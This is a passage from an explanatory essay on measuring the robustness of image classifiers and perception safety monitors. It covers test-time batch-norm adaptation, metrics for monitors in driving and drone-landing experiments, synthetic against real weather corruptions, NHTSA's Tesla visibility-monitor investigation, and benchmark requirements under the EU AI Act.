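It can do better if the classifier adapts. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used a component of many networks called batch normalisation. Some layers of these networks rescale their internal values by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread, both recorded during training. Corruption shifts the values, so the recorded figures no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues estimate new ones from a batch of *n* corrupted pictures and blend them with the old:

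$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the average from training, $\mu_t$ is the average in the new batch, and *N* sets how much weight the training average keeps. The method treats the variance the same way and requires no labels or retraining. Suppose the training average is 0, the average in fog is 3, and *N* is 16. With a batch of 8 foggy pictures, the network uses an average of 1, and with a batch of 48 it uses 2.25.

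These are the mCE values in percent for two versions of ResNet-50:

| Pictures per batch | Plain | With DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| 8 | 65.0 | 48.4 |
| Thousands | 62.2 | 45.4 |

For the plain network, even a single picture lowered the mCE to 71.4%, and 32 pictures gave nearly the full benefit. Schneider and colleagues took 25 networks from a public library, and every family among them improved, often by about 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reached the same conclusion.

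Schneider and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C understates robustness in many applications, though not all, because a classifier in use can often adapt to a flaw that recurs across images. A hospital's scanner, a dusty camera on a production line and a car in a sandstorm all produce a series of images with the same flaw. Schneider and colleagues recommend publishing scores with adaptation next to the usual ones.

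The gain depends on the images in a batch sharing the same kind of corruption. When the paper's own control experiment shuffled the corruptions and severities so that each batch contained a mixture, adaptation lowered the plain network's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ImageNet-A, whose pictures share no single flaw, the error stayed above 99%.

The gain also disappeared with very large training sets. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6% to 56.7% (lower is better). The same design pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures started at 51.7% and barely changed, and a larger version got slightly worse. The argument that benchmarks understate performance is therefore weaker for networks pretrained on web-scale data. Vision transformers usually have no batch normalisation to adjust, so they would need another way to adapt.

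A car might also gain less than the classifiers in these tests, where each batch held different photographs with the same corruption. A car's last 32 frames cover little more than a second and show almost the same stretch of road, so their averages would reflect the road as well as the fog.

The shift in the internal values might also serve as a warning that needs no labels. Schneider and colleagues found that the further the values had moved from those in training, the more mistakes the network made. Within one type of corruption, a straight line fitted to this relation predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 percentage points on average. A line fitted to one corruption and applied to another in the same group, such as from speckle noise to Gaussian noise, was off by 5 to 15 points. That is too imprecise for setting a threshold, but might be good enough to signal that a car's classifier is performing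 poorly.

A system can also do worse than its score when a condition such as fog lasts, because the system can repeat the same mistake from frame to frame. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of foggy frames wrong and the car identifies each sign by majority vote over five frames. If the mistakes were independent, the vote would be wrong 5.8% of the time. If the classifier instead misreads one sign in five, and misreads it in all five frames, the vote is wrong 20% of the time. Both classifiers would get the same score on a benchmark of shuffled single images.

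### What a mistake costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for the effect of a monitor on the whole system. They give every outcome a safety score *S* and a mission score *M*, which records how well the system does its job. Write *f* for the system without the monitor, *m* for the system with it, and \* for a system whose perception is never wrong. Over *n* test cases,

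$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(S_m(x_i) - S_f(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(S_*(x_i) - S_m(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(M_f(x_i) - M_m(x_i)\big)$$

The safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Their sum is the hazard of the unmonitored system. The availability cost is the useful work lost to alarms.

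In the simplest scoring, *S* is 0 when the system accepts a wrong answer and 1 otherwise, and *M* is 0 when it rejects a right answer and 1 otherwise. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 pictures wrong, and its monitor rejects 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones. The safety gain is 0.12, the residual hazard is 0.08 and the availability cost is 0.08.

A monitor can have a positive safety gain without being useful. Guerin and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 pictures, some with altered brightness, and found a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The first two sum to 0.325, the share of pictures that the classifier got wrong. The monitor therefore rejected 23% of the wrong answers (0.074 out of 0.325) and 23% of the right ones (0.154 out of 0.675). Rejecting pictures at random at that rate would have produced the same three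 numbers. A second monitor, which used features from a separate network, rejected 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones, only a little better than chance.

The simple scoring also treats all mistakes alike. Guerin and colleagues point out that misreading a 30 speed limit as 20 is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a 30 speed limit. More realistic scoring has to account for what the system does after each answer, and Guerin and colleagues tried this in two further experiments. Neither experiment uses a whole-image classifier, but the monitors also reject doubtful results.

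In the first experiment, a simulated car drives down a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if a network detects a pedestrian in a zone ahead. The monitor stops the car when the image has too little contrast or when detections appear implausibly from one frame to the next. Guerin and colleagues ran the scene 53 times, at 220 frames per run, with twelve kinds of image damage, including smoke, rain and sun flare.

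The second experiment is about a drone that has lost track of its position and has to land in a city. A network labels every pixel of a photograph as road, building, tree and so on, and proposes landing zones without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each zone again at higher resolution and rejects those that look unsafe. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 70 photographs and five altered versions of each.

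Guerin and colleagues scored both monitors in two ways, by whether they caught the network's errors and by what then happened to the system:

| Experiment | Measure | Catching errors | Outcome for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Pedestrian | Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Pedestrian | Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing | Safety gain | 0.805 | 0.108 |
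| Drone landing | Residual hazard | 0.195 | 0.212 |

The fall from 0.805 to 0.108 overstates the decline, because the two scorings start from different amounts of hazard (1.000 and 0.320). The drone's monitor removed 81% of the hazard in the first scoring and 34% in the second. For the pedestrian, the shares are 76% and 50%. Even after this adjustment, the monitors look much better at detecting errors than at providing protection.

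The drone's monitor can do harm by rejecting a good landing zone, since the next choice may be worse. A score that counts only the unsafe zones it catches leaves out this harm. In the car, an alarm stops the vehicle for the rest of the run. If each frame independently had a 6.5% chance of a false alarm, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames on average, so a modest rate per frame can stop the car early in its journey.

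The driving result is a rough estimate. About eight of the 53 runs (15%) would have ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented four of these. The car stops instantly and is never hit from behind, which makes the monitor look better. But a car that slowed down after an alarm and then carried on would lose much less than 80% of its driving time. The results depend as much on the fallback, meaning what the car does after an alarm, as on the monitor, and a benchmark of single images doesn't include a fallback.

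### Simulated weather against real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared networks on simulated and real corruptions. The networks label every pixel of a street scene, and all were trained on Cityscapes. For the simulated corruptions, they applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3 to other Cityscapes pictures. For the real ones, they used ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

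Each network's score was its mean intersection over union. For one class, such as "road", intersection over union is the number of road pixels that the network labels as road, divided by the number of pixels that are road, are labelled as road, or both. If 100 pixels are road and the network labels 90 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, the score for that class is 80/110, or 73%. The network's score is the average over all classes.

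These are the correlations between the networks' scores on simulated and on real pictures:

| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Using each network's worst corruption instead of the average raised the correlation slightly above 0.759. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions, because synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute.

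A correlation of 0.759 means that the networks' average scores on the simulated pictures account for about 58% of the variation between networks on the real ones, so the average is useful for a first selection among networks. It doesn't show how many mistakes a network will make in real weather, because the correlation could be the same even if every network did far worse there. The correlation also isn't adjusted for accuracy on clear pictures, so some of it probably reflects that better networks do better on all kinds of pictures.

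Individual corruptions can be poor substitutes for the weather they are named after. Simulated fog accounts for only 12% of the variation in how networks perform in real fog, and simulated frost predicts it better. One likely reason is that ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. The brightness corruption is also a poor predictor of performance at night, as expected, because it makes pictures lighter. A developer who wants to know how networks rank in fog should test them on at least some photographs of real fog.

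### A monitor on public roads

ACDC is still a labelled test set, and so are the tumour slides and wildlife photographs in WILDS. Their images come from real conditions, but they don't include what happened to a driver or patient afterwards. Accident investigations do record that, but only for cases that went wrong.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a monitor in Tesla's cars since October 2024. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and the driver has to stay ready to take over. The monitor, which Tesla added when it began to phase out radar in 2021, is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars.

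NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla developed an update after the fatal crash and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to its next stage, an engineering analysis. It had not found a defect, and the investigation was still open in July 2026.

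Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because the list leaves out every drive on which the monitor warned in time. It may also leave out some crashes, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. NHTSA's summary gives no test scores for the monitor, so readers can't tell from it whether a benchmark would have revealed the weakness.

What the agency has asked for since is more instructive. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from July, it asks Tesla for:

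- the miles driven each month in each driving mode, which would supply the missing denominator
- the time between the moment an obstruction such as fog comes into view and the moment the system recognises it
- the time from there to the alert, and from the alert to the system switching itself off
- the greatest distances at which it detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
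- the conditions that it cannot recognise

Most image benchmarks measure none of these times. Suppose a car drives into fog at 30 metres per second and crosses it in ten seconds. One monitor raises an alarm on every other frame from the start, and another raises none for five seconds and then one on every frame. Both flag half of the foggy frames, so they have the same detection rate, but the second doesn't warn the driver until the car is 150 metres into the fog.

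### Test scores as legal requirements

Laws on AI tend to state broad aims such as robustness and leave others to decide how to measure them. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission asks standards organisations to write technical standards, and a system that meets them counts as complying with the Act's corresponding requirements unless someone shows otherwise. If no such standard emerges, the Commission can adopt its own specifications.

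According to Roth and colleagues, this arrangement assumes that every requirement has a metric that captures it accurately, and that changing a system to meet a metric won't make it worse in other ways. They call it "specification overfitting" when improving a system's score on a required metric makes it worse at its main task or at meeting the aim behind the metric.

The ResNet-50 trained with Patch Gaussian would have met a requirement of average error below 50% on ImageNet-C, but nearly all of its advantage over plain training disappeared on ImageNet-C-bar.

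Research papers give regulators little help in relating benchmark scores to risk in use. Roth and colleagues examined 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured some property besides performance on the main task, from fields including image and language processing. In 62 papers the researchers also tried to improve the extra measure, and in 48 they checked how this affected other measures, but in 59 they gave no advice on how developers should use the results.

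A standard could require evidence about the test data as well as a score. Guerin and colleagues say that their three measures need a dataset that is large enough, comes from the conditions in which the system will work, and is correctly labeled. In their own experiments they assume that the data are representative, but they say that a developer would have to justify this strongly. They also warn that a monitor's results apply only to the network and operational design domain tested. If they are right, no score on a general benchmark such as ImageNet-C can certify a monitor for a car.

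### The case for benchmarks as fault injection

The missing quantities matter less if a benchmark is not meant as a sample of real use. Engineers have long tested safety mechanisms by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults to see whether the system handles them. An engineer who disconnects a sensor to see whether the backup takes over isn't estimating how often sensors come loose.

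Ferreira and colleagues built their monitor benchmark on a method of this kind called FARM, short for faults, activations, readouts and measures. The faults are the corruptions, attacks and novel classes, and the activations are the ordinary pictures given to the system. The readouts are the classifier's answers, the monitor's alarms, running time and memory use, and the measures are the scores computed from them. They forbid using the test pictures to build the classifier or the monitor.

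Corrupted test sets are useful because they are cheap, everyone can run the same ones, and they include conditions that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Developers can rerun them after every software change. In a simulator, as in the pedestrian experiment, developers can also play the same scene with and without the monitor, which is impossible on a real street. A failure can be worth fixing even if nobody knows how common its cause is. For example, two of the monitors in the NINCO tests accepted every plain black image.

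Fault-injection results can also be used to estimate risk if they are combined with data on how often each fault occurs in use. Suppose a fleet's records show that 2% of frames are foggy, and tests show that the classifier gets 30% of foggy frames wrong and the monitor misses 10% of those errors. The car then acts on a wrong answer caused by fog in 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06% of all frames. In a region where 20% of frames are foggy, the same test results give 0.6%.

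The defence requires that the injected fault behaves like the real one. Unplugging a sensor really disconnects it, but ImageNet-C's fog is simulated, and with a correlation of 0.349 it may be a poor imitation. Photographs of real fog from the car's own camera would show whether the 30% in this estimate is roughly right. That check would need far fewer photographs than measuring how often fog occurs and how often it leads to a crash.
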